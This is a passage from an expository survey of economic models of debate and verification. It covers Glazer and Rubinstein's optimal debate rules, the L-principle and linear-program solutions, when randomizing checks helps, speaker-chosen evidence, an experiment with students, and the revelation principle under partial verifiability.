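This happens because Ben's choice of reply also reveals which aspects he lacks. If he had aspect 2, he would have used it to answer 1, so by showing 3 instead he reveals that aspect 2 favors Anna. She then has 1 and 2, he has 3, and the judge knows nothing about 4 and 5. There are four possible combinations for those two aspects, and Anna has the majority in three of them, so the judge would want to side with her even without having committed to the rule. Similarly, when Anna argues 3 and Ben answers with 1, he reveals that he doesn't have 4.

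Every optimal rule breaks the principle, and the proof above shows why. A claim about two aspects leaves Ben one winning reply, and a claim about three leaves him two. An optimal rule contains five claims, of which two or three are about three aspects and the rest are about two, so Ben has at most eight winning replies in all. Five aspects form ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither aspect is a winning reply to the other. In the table, these pairs are 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 3 and 5.

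The table also contains the opposite case. As Blanchenay notes, 4 and 5 each beat the other as a reply, so whoever speaks last has the advantage. This is consistent with the principle as Glazer and Rubinstein worded it in 2001, but it violates their stricter version in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, which requires that exactly one of any two arguments rebut the other.

### What a distant reply gives away

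People draw similar conclusions in ordinary conversation. In one of Rubinstein's examples, someone about to fly to London asks a friend there whether the weather is stormy, and the friend answers that it is not raining hard. The traveler concludes that it is raining. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by assuming that the speaker wants to help, and so would have said it was dry if it was. A judge can assume that a debater wants to win, though not that he wants to help, so the judge can infer that a debater who did not use a better argument probably did not have one.

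Glazer and Rubinstein thought that people apply this reasoning to distance. If the second speaker answers the first speaker's case with a faraway one, listeners will suspect that the nearer cases were against him. They found the closest precedent in a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a speaker can show only one of several equally informative signals. The judge does best to fix an order for the signals in advance and to treat showing the fourth, for example, as an admission that the first three were unfavorable.

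To test their intuition, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The student has proof that it improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but has time to mention only one of them. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When they replaced Bangkok with Amsterdam for a second group of 62 students, 78 percent chose Brussels.

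Students might have thought that neighboring cities tend to develop alike, which would make Manila relevant for a different reason. Another 58 students therefore got a question about the two television channels. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 percent preferred Wednesday's. In a further question, a friend praises the musician on the far left of a band, and the student can reply that the musician next to him was terrible, or that the fourth from the left was. About 66 percent of the students thought the first reply more persuasive, though Glazer and Rubinstein do not report how many students answered this question.

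Rubinstein reports larger surveys with similar results. Of about 600 students, 51 percent chose Manila against Bangkok, 23 percent chose Mexico City, and 13 percent each chose Cairo and Brussels. In the Amsterdam version, 71 percent chose Brussels. Random answers would have given each city about a quarter, so these majorities are too large to be an accident.

The students' answers are still weak evidence for the theory. They said which reply they would choose, but nobody tested what a judge would infer from it. Some may have picked Manila because a reply about the same region seems more relevant, without considering what the other replies would reveal. Even in the television question, students may have believed the facts were related, since a viewer may expect Wednesday's programs to resemble Tuesday's. Rubinstein also points out that he is trying to persuade his readers, who do not know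 whether he reports the experiments that failed.

Survey respondents gave less support to the one-speaker rule. Rubinstein described an exam with three questions on one page and two on another. An examinee has to show that he can answer at least three of the five questions, but has time to answer only two of his choice. In theory, two correct answers from the same page should be more convincing than one from each page. Of 1,300 respondents, 28 percent agreed and 19 percent thought the opposite. More than half saw no difference, and Rubinstein concedes that one could count the result for or against the theory.

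### Rules that people can put into words

The surveys also don't show people using anything like the optimal table. Under that table, 5 is a winning reply to 2, although 3 and 4 are nearer to 2, and 2 is not a winning reply to 3. Glazer and Rubinstein would not expect to find such a rule in practice, because real debaters need rules they can state in ordinary language. For the five cities, the obvious distinction is between the two in the Far East, Bangkok and Manila, and the other three. Among rules that use only this distinction, the best one for an argument followed by a reply requires Ben to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region.

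This fits the students' choice of Manila, but it leads to seven errors. Anna wrongly wins if she has only the two Far Eastern cities. She wrongly loses in the six states where she has one Far Eastern city and two of the others, because Ben always has an answer from the right region. A judge who hears only Anna and asks her for two cities from the same group makes four errors. So if the rule has to use these words, the judge makes fewer errors by hearing only one side.

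Other vocabularies lead to different numbers of errors. Glazer and Rubinstein consider five people in a row, where the second debater has to answer with a neighbor of the person the first debater mentioned. This rule, which is close to what the students did with the band, causes five errors. If the five people are two couples and a single person, and the debaters can refer only to these relationships, the minimum is six. If the debaters can say only that one person ranks above or below another, the minimum is ten, which is no better than reading two reports at random.

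A judge could also take the idea of distance more literally. Suppose Anna is expected to show the first aspect in her favor, and Ben the first one after it in his. The judge counts every aspect a debater skips for the other side. If he then rules for the debater who seems to have more aspects, and for Anna in a tie, he makes seven errors. In AABBB, for example, Anna shows 1 and Ben shows 3, so the judge correctly infers that 2 is Anna's. He then counts two aspects for her and one for Ben, and wrongly rules for her.

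The model therefore gives a reason why a reply's strength may depend on what it answers, but it does not predict which replies will be strong. Renumbering the aspects turns one optimal table into another, so nothing about aspect 2 itself makes it the right answer to aspect 1. Lipman (1999), in *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language*, made a more general objection of this kind. If words get their meaning only from how people use them in a game, then "I live in Wisconsin and it is cold" could just as well mean something about hunger and Israel. Real language has a structure that makes meanings easier to remember, and Lipman suggested that limited memory might explain that structure. A theory of persuasion that included this might also explain why people settle on Manila.

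### How much depends on the example

Glazer and Rubinstein wanted the smallest example that would show the effect, rather than a general theory of debate. Three aspects would be too few, because one speaker could prove his case by showing two of them, so they used five. They do not show that a reply would keep its advantage with more aspects.

In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet studied larger numbers of aspects and arguments, but only with a single speaker. With 21 aspects and three arguments, they tried rules that divide the aspects into groups and require three from the same group. The best rule they found used seven groups of three and erred in 21 percent of states. With only three groups, the best rule erred in 47 percent. Accepting any three aspects would be nearly useless, because a speaker can almost always find three out of 21 in his favor. If the judge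 accepts only one particular set of aspects, the best set contains a single aspect, even when he has time for more. With about 20 aspects, he then errs about 40 percent of the time. They left debates with replies for later work.

The count of errors also gives every mistake equal weight, so ruling against Anna when all five aspects favor her counts the same as ruling against her when three do. Glazer and Rubinstein agree that the first mistake feels bigger. Equal weighting matters little for their optimal rules, which go wrong only when the aspects split three to two. It would matter more if some aspects were more important than others, since a majority of aspects might then favor the wrong decision.

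The most important restriction is that debaters can only show aspects in their own favor. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the errors disappear if Anna may also concede an aspect to Ben. She then has ten possible openings instead of five, and the judge can treat each one as a claim that a different set of three aspects favors her. The aspects are again arranged in a circle. If Anna shows an aspect, she claims it and the next two. If she concedes one, she claims the one before it and the two after it. The ten claims cover every way for exactly three aspects to favor her, and Ben can refute any false claim by showing one aspect.

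Letting Anna make unproven claims works just as well. She names three aspects that she says favor her, and Ben wins if he can show that one of them favors him. If three aspects really do favor her, she can name those, and Ben can't refute her. If fewer do, at least one of the three she names must favor Ben. The judge never errs and has to look at only one piece of evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein excluded this procedure because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments are related.

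## The best rule when a judge can check one of two facts, 2004

The friend could safely let Anna make unproven claims about the five reports because Ben knew which part of a false claim to expose. A judge who hears only one speaker must decide for himself which part to check. In 2004, Glazer and Rubinstein studied this problem for requests that depend on two aspects. They showed how to compute the best rule for any such request and found that the judge never needs a lottery more complex than a fair coin toss.

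### The model

The speaker's type is a pair of values, one for each aspect, and some pairs justify the request. The judge commits to a procedure before hearing the speaker. After hearing the speaker, he either rules at once or checks one aspect first, and his ruling can depend on what he heard and what he found. He may choose at random whether to check and which aspect to check.

Liars are not fined, so people with unjustified requests have nothing to lose by trying, and the judge can only choose which errors to make.

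### One good score

Suppose a worker's record in each of two jobs is a score between 0 and 1. All pairs of scores are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire the worker if the scores add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the worker says, a best rule is to check the first job and hire if that score is at least 1/2. The employer then wrongly hires people with scores like 0.7 and 0.1, and wrongly rejects people with scores like 0.3 and 0.9. Each group makes up an eighth of all workers, so the error probability is 1/4.

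He could instead ask for both scores, toss a coin to decide which one to check, and hire the worker if that part of the claim is true. Deserving workers always get the job by telling the truth. But an undeserving worker can give one score correctly and exaggerate the other, which works half the time. Half of all workers are undeserving, so the error probability is again 1/4.

The employer does better if he asks for one good score. Let *z* be the lowest score that counts as good. The worker names a job in which he reached it, and the employer rings that job and hires him if the claim is true. If *z* is at least 1/2, the employer wrongly hires the undeserving workers who have one score above *z*, a share of (1 − *z*)² of all workers. He wrongly rejects the deserving workers whose scores are both below *z*, a share of (2*z* − 1)²/2. The error probability is therefore

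(1 − *z*)² + (2*z* − 1)²/2.

The probability of error is lowest at *z* = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. The worker's statement helps only by directing the call to his better job.

Borderline cases show why the threshold is 2/3. A worker whose first score is exactly 2/3 and whose second is lower deserves the job if the second is between 1/3 and 2/3 but not if it is below 1/3, and the two cases are equally likely. Lowering the threshold would let in mostly undeserving workers, while raising it would turn away mostly deserving ones. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that a similar condition holds for any best fixed rule. A value should win the case only if, among the people who have it and have no winning value in the other aspect, the deserving are at least as common as the undeserving.

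### The L-principle

To show that no rule can beat 1/6, Glazer and Rubinstein looked at three types at a time. One type deserves to win. The other two don't, but one shares the deserving type's first aspect and the other shares its second. For example, if an employer wants only people who did well in both jobs, the three types are "good, good", "good, bad" and "bad, good". In a grid of all types, the three types form the corners of an L.

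The *L-principle* is that under any rule, the error probabilities of these three types add up to at least 1. If (*i*, *j*) is the deserving type, (*i*, *s*) and (*t*, *j*) are the undeserving ones, and *e* is the chance that the judge rules wrongly on a type, then

*e*(*i*, *j*) + *e*(*i*, *s*) + *e*(*t*, *j*) ≥ 1.

For the proof, suppose that all three types make the statement that gives the deserving type his best chance of winning. If the deserving type loses, that is an error. If he wins without a check, both undeserving types win too. If he wins after a check of the first aspect, so does (*i*, *s*), because the judge has heard the same statement and found the same value. If he wins after a check of the second aspect, so does (*t*, *j*). The judge therefore errs on at least one of the three types whatever the outcome of his lottery, so the three chances of error add up to at least 1.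 An undeserving type may have a better statement to make, but that can only increase the sum.

The judge can tell the deserving type apart from the impostor (*i*, *s*) by checking his second aspect, or from the impostor (*t*, *j*) by checking his first, but can't check both. Glazer and Rubinstein note that a model of evidence by Bull and Watson rules out this difficulty by assuming that anyone who can distinguish himself from each of two other types can distinguish himself from both at once.

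If a problem contains several L's that share no types, the judge makes at least one error in each L. In the grid below, each aspect has a value from 1 to 5, all 25 types are equally likely, and the request is justified if the values add up to at least 7. "Yes" marks the deserving types, and each letter from *a* to *e* marks the three corners of one L.

| Second value | First value 1 | First value 2 | First value 3 | First value 4 | First value 5 |
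|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *a* | yes, *a* | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | *b* | *e* | yes, *b* | yes, *e* | yes |
| 3 | *c* | | | yes, *c* | yes |
| 2 | *d* | | | *e* | yes, *d* |
| 1 | | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |

There are five separate L's, so every rule makes at least five errors. A judge who asks the speaker to show a 5 makes exactly five. He wrongly accepts (1, 5) and (5, 1), and wrongly rejects (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4).

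The same argument works for scores between 0 and 1. If all pairs of scores form a square, the rule that asks for a score of 2/3 errs on three triangles, each covering 1/18 of the square. Every type in these triangles belongs to an L, as in these examples:

| Where the rule errs | Deserving type | Undeserving types |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores are below 2/3 but add up to at least 1 | (7/12, 7/12) | (3/12, 7/12) and (7/12, 3/12) |
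| The first score is above 2/3 but the total is below 1 | (10/12, 5/12) | (10/12, 1/12) and (2/12, 5/12) |
| The second score is above 2/3 but the total is below 1 | (5/12, 10/12) | (1/12, 10/12) and (5/12, 2/12) |

In the first row, the rule errs on the deserving type, and lowering either of his scores by 1/3 gives one of the two undeserving types. In the second row, the rule errs on the undeserving type (10/12, 1/12). Raising his second score by 1/3 gives the deserving type, and then lowering the first score by 2/3 gives the other undeserving type. The third row is the second with the two scores swapped.

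These steps work for every type in the three triangles. Each step moves a whole triangle without changing its size, and the resulting nine triangles don't overlap. They come closest to overlapping where the first score is below 1/3 and the second is between 1/3 and 2/3. That region contains one triangle from the first row and one from the second, but the scores add up to at least 2/3 in the first triangle and to less than 2/3 in the second. So every rule makes errors that amount to at least 1/18 of the square for each row, and 3/18 = 1/6 in total.

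### The linear program

Finding enough separate L's takes some luck, and in some problems there aren't enough of them. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore gave a general method that treats the error probabilities themselves as the unknowns. If there are finitely many types and *p*(*x*) is the share of type *x*, choose the numbers *e*(*x*) to minimize

Σ *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*),

subject to two conditions. No *e*(*x*) may be negative, and the three values in every L must add up to at least 1. This is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely.

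By the L-principle, the errors of every rule satisfy these conditions, so no rule can do better than the program's solution. Some rule does equally well, but this is less obvious, because the conditions also allow errors that no rule could produce. Suppose three deserving types have the values (*i*, *j*), (*i*, *s*) and (*t*, *j*). No rule can always accept the first and always reject the other two, because one of those two could copy the first type's statement and sometimes be accepted. But none of the three is undeserving, so they don't form an L, and the program has no condition on the sum of their errors.

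Glazer and Rubinstein showed that the solution always gives a working rule. The judge asks the speaker for his type and rejects anyone who admits to being undeserving. If the speaker claims to be a deserving type (*i*, *j*), the judge takes two numbers from the solution. The first, *a*, is the smallest error probability among undeserving types whose first value is *i*, and the second, *b*, is the smallest among those whose second value is *j*. Either number is 1 if no such type exists. The judge then rejects with probability *e*(*i*, *j*), checks the first aspect with probability *a*, and checks the second with probability *b*. After a check, he accepts if the claim about that aspect is true.

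These probabilities add up to at least 1 because of the condition on each L. If *e*(*i*, *j*) is positive, they add up to exactly 1, since otherwise a smaller *e*(*i*, *j*) would also meet the conditions. If *e*(*i*, *j*) is zero and they add up to more than 1, the judge reduces *a* or *b* until the total is 1.

An undeserving speaker can win only if he claims to be a deserving type who shares one of his aspects and the judge checks that aspect. The chance of this is never higher than the speaker's number in the solution, because *a* and *b* are the smallest numbers that apply. A deserving speaker who tells the truth loses with probability *e*(*i*, *j*). The rule's errors are therefore no larger than those in the solution, and they can't be smaller, because the solution is the minimum.

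Suppose 50 percent of applicants did well in both jobs, 30 percent only in the first, 10 percent only in the second, and 10 percent in neither. The employer wants to hire those who did well in both. There is only one L, so its three error probabilities must add up to 1, and he errs least often if the whole error falls on the rarest of the three types, the applicants who did well only in the second job. When an applicant claims to have done well in both jobs, *a* is therefore zero and *b* is one, so the employer always checks the second job. He errs 10 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if he tossed a coin to choose which job to check and 50 percent if he hired nobody.

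A judge who follows such a rule only needs to know whether the claim he checks is true. In the model, he can also react to the exact value he finds, but doing so never reduces his errors further.

### When tossing a coin helps

Tossing a coin helps the judge in the case of the two witnesses. Suppose each testimony can have one of *I* values, such as the hour at which the witness saw the suspect, and all combinations are equally likely. The judge wants to release the suspect if the testimonies differ. He asks the lawyer what each witness said, tosses a coin to decide which testimony to investigate, and releases the suspect if the lawyer described that one correctly. If the testimonies differ, the lawyer tells the truth and wins. If they agree, the lawyer has to misdescribe at least one of them to claim that they differ, and he can win half the time. There are *I* combinations in which they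 agree, so the judge makes *I*/2 errors.

Without a coin, the judge makes at least *I* − 1 errors. If he rules wrongly on every pair of matching testimonies, he makes *I* errors. Otherwise he correctly keeps the suspect in custody for at least one matching pair, say (3, 3). By the L-principle, he must then err on either (5, 5) or (3, 5), and the same holds for every other value in place of 5, so he makes at least *I* − 1 errors. He can make exactly *I* − 1 by asking for a testimony whose value is not 1. Any two different testimonies include such a value, so he errs only on the matching pairs other than (1, 1).

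With ten possible values, a judge who releases everybody errs 10 percent of the time. The best fixed rule reduces this only to 9 percent, while using the coin reduces it to 5 percent. A fixed rule can pass the borderline test without being the best. For example, with four possible values, the judge could accept any testimony with the value 3 or 4. This rule passes the test but makes four errors, compared with three if he also accepts the value 2.

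No lottery brings the total error probability below *I*/2. With three possible values, any two of the matching pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) form an L with a deserving type. For example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) form one with (1, 2). If the judge never errs on deserving types, the error probabilities of any two matching pairs must add up to at least 1. If each probability is either 0 or 1, at least two must be 1, so the total is at least 2. With lotteries, adding the three constraints counts each matching pair twice, so the total is at least 1.5, which the judge reaches by erring with probability 1/2 on each pair. Errors on deserving types would not lower this total, because each deserving type belongs to only one of these three L's, while each matching pair belongs to two. The same calculation gives *I*/2 for any number of values.

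Tossing a coin doesn't help if the lawyer has to show that the testimonies agree. With *I* ≥ 3 possible values, the judge does best to reject every request without checking anything, which results in *I* errors. The deserving type (1, 1) forms an L with (2, 1) and (1, 2), (2, 2) forms one with (3, 2) and (2, 3), and so on, up to (*I*, *I*) with (1, *I*) and (*I*, 1). These *I* L's don't overlap, so no rule makes fewer errors. With ten values, tossing a coin would lead to 45 errors instead of 10, because each of the 90 undeserving types would win half the time.

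With three values, rejecting everyone leads to three errors in nine cases, and 1/3 is the highest error probability the best rule can have in any problem with two aspects. If a share *δ* of requests is justified, the judge errs with probability *δ* when he rejects everyone, and with probability at most (1 − *δ*)/2 when he tosses a coin to decide which aspect to check. The smaller of the two is never more than 1/3. A judge who can check nothing may err up to half the time.

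### Why a fair coin is enough

Alon proved in *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics- II* that the program always has a solution in which every error probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. The judge therefore doesn't need a lottery with unusual odds, such as checking the first aspect 37 percent of the time.

Alon's proof reduces the problem to equations with at most two unknowns each, all with coefficients of 1 or −1. If a chain of these equations starts from a known value of 0 or 1, all its unknowns are whole numbers. If the chain forms a loop, as it does for the three matching pairs of testimonies, solving it may require dividing by two, but never by any other number.

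Because *a* and *b* come from the solution, they are also 0, 1/2 or 1. After any claim that would justify the request, the judge therefore needs only one of four responses:

- reject the request;
- toss a coin, and either reject the request or check one particular aspect;
- toss a coin to decide which aspect to check;
- check one particular aspect for certain.

When the judge checks part of a claim, he accepts if that part is true. Under such a rule, deserving speakers can do no better than to tell the truth, and undeserving speakers pretend to be a deserving type that matches them on one of the two facts. Glazer and Rubinstein also proved that the rule is credible, meaning the judge would want to follow it even if he hadn't committed to it.

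Glazer and Rubinstein originally conjectured that the judge would never need a coin toss that could lead him to reject a deserving speaker outright. Alon found a counterexample to the mathematical form of this conjecture. Glazer and Rubinstein then built a problem with 56 equally likely types in which every best rule leaves the ruling on at least one deserving type to chance, even if the speaker tells the truth.

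### When a fixed demand is enough

Real judges may find it awkward to toss coins. Glazer and Rubinstein gave two conditions that together make this unnecessary when all pairs of scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The first is monotonicity, which means that a higher score in either aspect never turns a justified request into an unjustified one. The second is convexity of the undeserving types, which means that any mixture of two undeserving types, such as the point halfway between them, is also undeserving. If both hold, the judge can set a threshold for each aspect and accept anyone who reaches at least one, and no lottery does better. The proof uses the same three families of L's as the example with 2/3, with their sizes adjusted.

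An employer who cares about a worker's average performance meets both conditions, so he can simply ask for one reference that is good enough. The judge with two witnesses doesn't meet the first condition, because a higher value in one testimony can make the two agree.

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that a fixed rule will do as well as a random one. Suppose each score is a whole number from 1 to 5, and a worker deserves the job unless he scored a 1 in either job or a 2 in both. Higher scores never hurt him, but (1, 5) and (5, 1) are undeserving while (3, 3), halfway between them, is deserving. If the employer tosses a coin to choose which score to check, every undeserving worker except (1, 1) gets the job half the time, so the rule makes 4.5 errors on average. No rule makes fewer. A fixed rule makes a whole number of errors, so it must make at least five. Always checking the first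 job and hiring anyone who scored at least 2 there makes exactly five.

The exception for two 2s causes the difference. If workers with two 2s deserved the job, the fixed check and the coin would both make four errors, and no rule could make fewer. With the exception, (1, 5), (5, 1) and (2, 2) are linked in the same way as the three matching testimonies, and the employer can make fewer errors by using a coin to split them among the three.

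### More aspects and more checks

The results about fixed rules don't carry over to three aspects. Suppose each of three aspects is good or bad, all eight types are equally likely, and the request is justified if at least two aspects are good. The speaker names two aspects, and the judge checks one of them at random and accepts if it is good. The buyer in Ball and Gao's model checks in the same way. The judge errs only on the three types with a single good aspect, each of whom wins half the time, so he makes 1.5 errors on average across the eight types. This is the minimum, because the L-principle still applies if each undeserving type differs from the deserving one in a different single aspect, and the three types are again linked in a loop. Any fixed rule makes at least two errors, so a judge who cares about the average has to randomize here, which he never needs to do with two aspects.

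One check is also less effective when there are more aspects to lie about. If the judge picks one of *n* aspects at random, he catches a lie about one aspect with probability 1/*n*. If he combines this rule with the option of rejecting everyone, as before, his error probability is at most 1/3 with two aspects, 2/5 with three, and 9/19 with ten, which is close to the 1/2 he can guarantee without any check. A second random check lowers the bound for three aspects from 2/5 to 1/4. In the example where two good aspects out of three justify the request, two checks remove all errors, because the judge can check both aspects the speaker names.

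Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the linear program gives the best rule and that a fair coin is enough, but only when there are two aspects. In general, the best rule may be much harder to compute. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) cites Sher's result that finding the best rule is NP-hard in a related model, where the speaker presents the evidence. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

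Most later models with more facts or more checks address a different problem. In *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2024) let a judge check a limited number of claimants, but each check reveals everything about the person. In *Selected Facts*, Antic and Chakraborty (2022) allow any number of facts and require an expert to reveal a certain number of them truthfully. But in their main model the expert chooses the rule for selecting facts, and the judge follows her recommendation if it is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

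If all types are equally likely, their expert gets every ruling she wants when she can match each undeserving type with a different deserving type that shares the required number of facts. A lawyer who has to reveal one of two testimonies can do this. She matches (1, 1) with (1, 2), (2, 2) with (2, 3), and so on, ending with (*I*, *I*) and (*I*, 1). When the truth is (1, 1) or (1, 2), she shows that the first witness said 1 and says the case is one of these two. The judge considers both equally likely and releases the suspect. She wins every case this way, and the judge makes *I* errors, twice as many as when he designs the rule and checks a testimony himself. Matching becomes harder as she has to reveal more facts, because fewer types have that many facts in common.

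The model also limits the judge to a yes-or-no ruling. The L-principle is about how often he gives the wrong answer, so it doesn't apply directly if he can grant part of a request. An employer, for example, may be able to offer a trial period or a lower wage.

### What people do with one check

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested a version of the model with students in Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a speaker saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and told a judge what they were. The judge, who could not commit to a rule, chose one card to look at and then accepted or rejected the hand. The speaker earned a point if the judge accepted. The judge earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In one set of sessions, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11.

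In theory, a judge should accept a hand only if it contains a 7 or higher, which he can check by looking at the higher of the two claimed cards. This rule is wrong for 15 of the 81 possible hands, so it is right 81 percent of the time. Judges in the experiment were right 78 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In sessions where they couldn't look at any card, they were right 52 percent of the time, less than the 56 percent they would have achieved by rejecting every hand.

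The judges came close to the theoretical maximum without following the theoretical rule. Their behavior was more like checking claims at random for lies than requiring one high card. When a speaker claimed a good hand with two different cards, the judges checked the higher one about 65 percent of the time, and no judge did so every time. They nearly always rejected a hand when they caught a lie. When the claim they checked was true, they usually accepted the hand, even if the card was well below 7.

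If speakers with bad hands had always said whatever was most likely to get them accepted, a judge who chose what to check purely at random would have been right only 73 percent of the time. But about a fifth of the speakers with bad hands described them truthfully, even though judges rejected almost everyone who admitted to a bad hand. This helped the judges, but they could have made better use of how speakers behaved. Burdea and colleagues calculated that a judge who responded optimally to the speakers' actual behavior would have been right 85 percent of the time. A judge could have come close to that by checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was both true and high enough.

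## When the speaker chooses which evidence to show, 2006

The speaker often chooses what evidence the judge sees. An applicant picks the work sample she brings to an interview, and a lawyer picks the document he puts before the court. In their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that minimizes the judge's errors in this situation. They proved that adding chance to the rule never helps. The judge's rules are therefore simpler than those of a judge who chooses what to check, but in some problems he errs more often.

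### The model

Each type of speaker has a list of statements he can prove, and he makes exactly one of them, which may combine several facts. If a speaker can prove two things and has time for both, his list has four entries: saying nothing, proving the first, proving the second, and proving both. If he has time for only one, the last entry is removed. The judge commits to a rule that gives each statement a probability of acceptance. The speaker knows the rule and picks the statement on his list that is most likely to be accepted. He makes no unproven claims beforehand, and the judge checks nothing afterwards.

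In one example, a television producer wants a guest with strong views of any kind. The candidate may be a hawk (20 percent), a dove (20 percent), a pretender who can talk like either (30 percent), or an ignorant person who can only keep quiet (30 percent). Real hawks and doves can argue only their own side.

A naive producer who hears the hawk's case reasons that the candidate is either a hawk or a pretender, and that pretenders are more common, so he decides against inviting him. He does the same with the dove's case, so he invites nobody and errs 40 percent of the time. If he instead commits to inviting anyone who makes either case, he errs only on the pretenders, who are 30 percent of candidates. The naive producer counts the pretenders twice, although each of them can make only one of the two cases.

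### Why chance does not help

The producer could also invite such candidates only some of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this never helps by starting from any rule that makes some rulings at random and removing the randomness step by step.

Let *α* be the lowest acceptance probability in the rule that is above 0 and below 1. If at least half of the speakers who can get *α* but nothing better are deserving, the judge raises *α* to the next higher probability in the rule, or to 1 if there is none. This doesn't affect speakers outside the group, who either have an option at least as good already or can't make the statements accepted with probability *α*. Within the group, the deserving speakers gain at least as much in total as the undeserving ones, so the judge's errors don't increase.

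If most of the group is undeserving, the judge lowers *α* to 0. Everyone in the group is then certain to lose, because their other statements already had no chance of winning, and again the judge's errors don't increase. Either way, the rule now has one fewer intermediate probability, and the judge can repeat the step until none are left.

For example, suppose the producer tosses a coin to decide whether to accept a candidate who makes either case. He is wrong half the time about hawks, doves and pretenders, who together make up 70 percent of candidates, so he errs 35 percent of the time. Because the group contains more hawks and doves than pretenders, he should raise the probability of acceptance from 1/2 to 1, which reduces his errors to 30 percent.

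Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, found that chance has no value in a class of problems with several speakers either.

### What the coin was for

In the case of the two witnesses with ten possible values, a coin flip reduced the judge's errors from 9 percent to 5 percent because the lawyer couldn't tell which half of his story was safe to falsify. If the lawyer chooses which testimony to show, he can say whatever he likes about the other one because nobody will check it, and the judge's error rate returns to 9 percent. A judge who chooses what to check but doesn't randomize does no better, since the lawyer can predict the judge's choice. Sher (2014) makes the general point in *Persuasion and dynamic communication* that a judge doesn't need to ask a question the speaker can predict, because the speaker can simply bring the answer.

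So a judge does worse by letting the speaker choose the evidence only if the judge's best rule for checking it himself requires randomizing. The employer who wants a worker with a good average score does equally well whether he calls the former employer himself or the worker brings a reference.

### L's with more corners

The L-principle also holds in this model, but an L may now include more than two undeserving types. It consists of a deserving type *x* and a set *T* of undeserving types who can between them make every statement that *x* can make. The error probabilities then satisfy

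*e*(*x*) + Σ *e*(*t*) ≥ 1,

where the sum runs over the types *t* in *T*. The reason is the same as before. Whatever statement serves *x* best, somebody in *T* can make it too, and so wins at least as often as *x* does.

The judge can again find the best rule by minimizing the total error probability, subject to the condition on each L. Because he doesn't need to randomize, each *e*(*x*) must now be 0 or 1, so every L must contain at least one case that he always gets wrong. In the producer's problem, the hawk and the pretender form one L, and the dove and the pretender form another. The producer can satisfy both conditions by erring on the pretenders, for a total error probability of 30 percent, or on the hawks and the doves, for 40 percent.

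The solution also determines which statements the judge accepts. He accepts a statement if some deserving type with *e* = 0 can make it and every undeserving type who can make it has *e* = 1. Each deserving type with *e* = 0 has at least one such statement. If one had none, then for each statement he can make, some undeserving type with *e* = 0 could make it too, and together they would form an L without an error. No undeserving type with *e* = 0 can make an accepted statement, so the rule makes no errors beyond those in the solution.

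### Is 0.9 more persuasive than 0.6?

Another example in the 2006 paper has three independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker wants to convince the judge that the middle value is above 1/2, which is true if at least two of the three are. He can show only one value. Glazer and Rubinstein ask whether showing 0.9 should persuade the judge more than showing 0.6.

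If the speaker shows his highest value, it tends to be higher when two or three values are above 1/2 than when only one is. A judge who accepts any value above 1/2 errs whenever exactly one value is that high, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to about 0.71, the best choice, reduces his error rate to about 29 percent.

But the judge errs only 25 percent of the time if he names one value in advance, say the first, and accepts if the speaker shows that it is above 1/2. He errs when the first value is high and the other two are low, and when the first is low and the other two are high. Each happens 1/8 of the time. A first value of 0.6 is as good as 0.9, because the speaker no longer selects which of the three to show, and so the judge can learn nothing about the other two from its exact size. The judge could also accept a high value in either the first or the second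 position. He would again err 25 percent of the time, but always in the speaker's favor.

To see that no rule does better, reflect any of the three values across 1/2, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, for example. This produces eight equally likely combinations, from high-high-high to low-low-low. High-high-low shares its first and third values with high-low-low and its second with low-high-low, so these three combinations form an L. The other two combinations with exactly two high values form L's in the same way. Each combination with a single high value belongs to two of the three L's, and no combination belongs to all three. Since every L contains at least one error, the judge makes at least two errors in every eight combinations.

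If the judge chose which aspect to check, this would be the earlier problem with three aspects, each good or bad. A random check would then lower his error probability to 3/16, or 1.5 errors in eight. Letting the speaker choose raises it to 1/4.

### When honesty gets in the way

Under the best rules in the 2004 model, deserving speakers could tell the truth. Economists often consider only rules under which everyone reports his type truthfully, because of a result called the *revelation principle*. The usual argument is that the judge can take any rule, ask each speaker for his true type, and then treat him as if he had said whatever would have served him best under the original rule. No speaker then gains by lying, because reporting his true type already gets him the best result he could have had under the original rule.

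In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), Green and Laffont asked when this works if the facts limit what a speaker can claim. Suppose applicants have one, two or three years of experience, in equal numbers, and nobody can exaggerate by more than a year without getting caught. The employer wants people with at least two years. If he accepts only those who claim three, he never errs, because people with two years can claim three and people with one year can't.

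This rule works only because the people with two years lie. If the employer asks for the truth and accepts anyone who says two, people with one year will also say two. To keep everyone honest, he has to accept people with one year at least as often as those with two, and people with two at least as often as those with three. The best such rule accepts everybody and is wrong a third of the time.

Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* rules out such cases by requiring that if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. The example violates this condition because one year can pass for two and two can pass for three, but one can't pass for three. The revelation principle is guaranteed to hold if and only if the condition holds.

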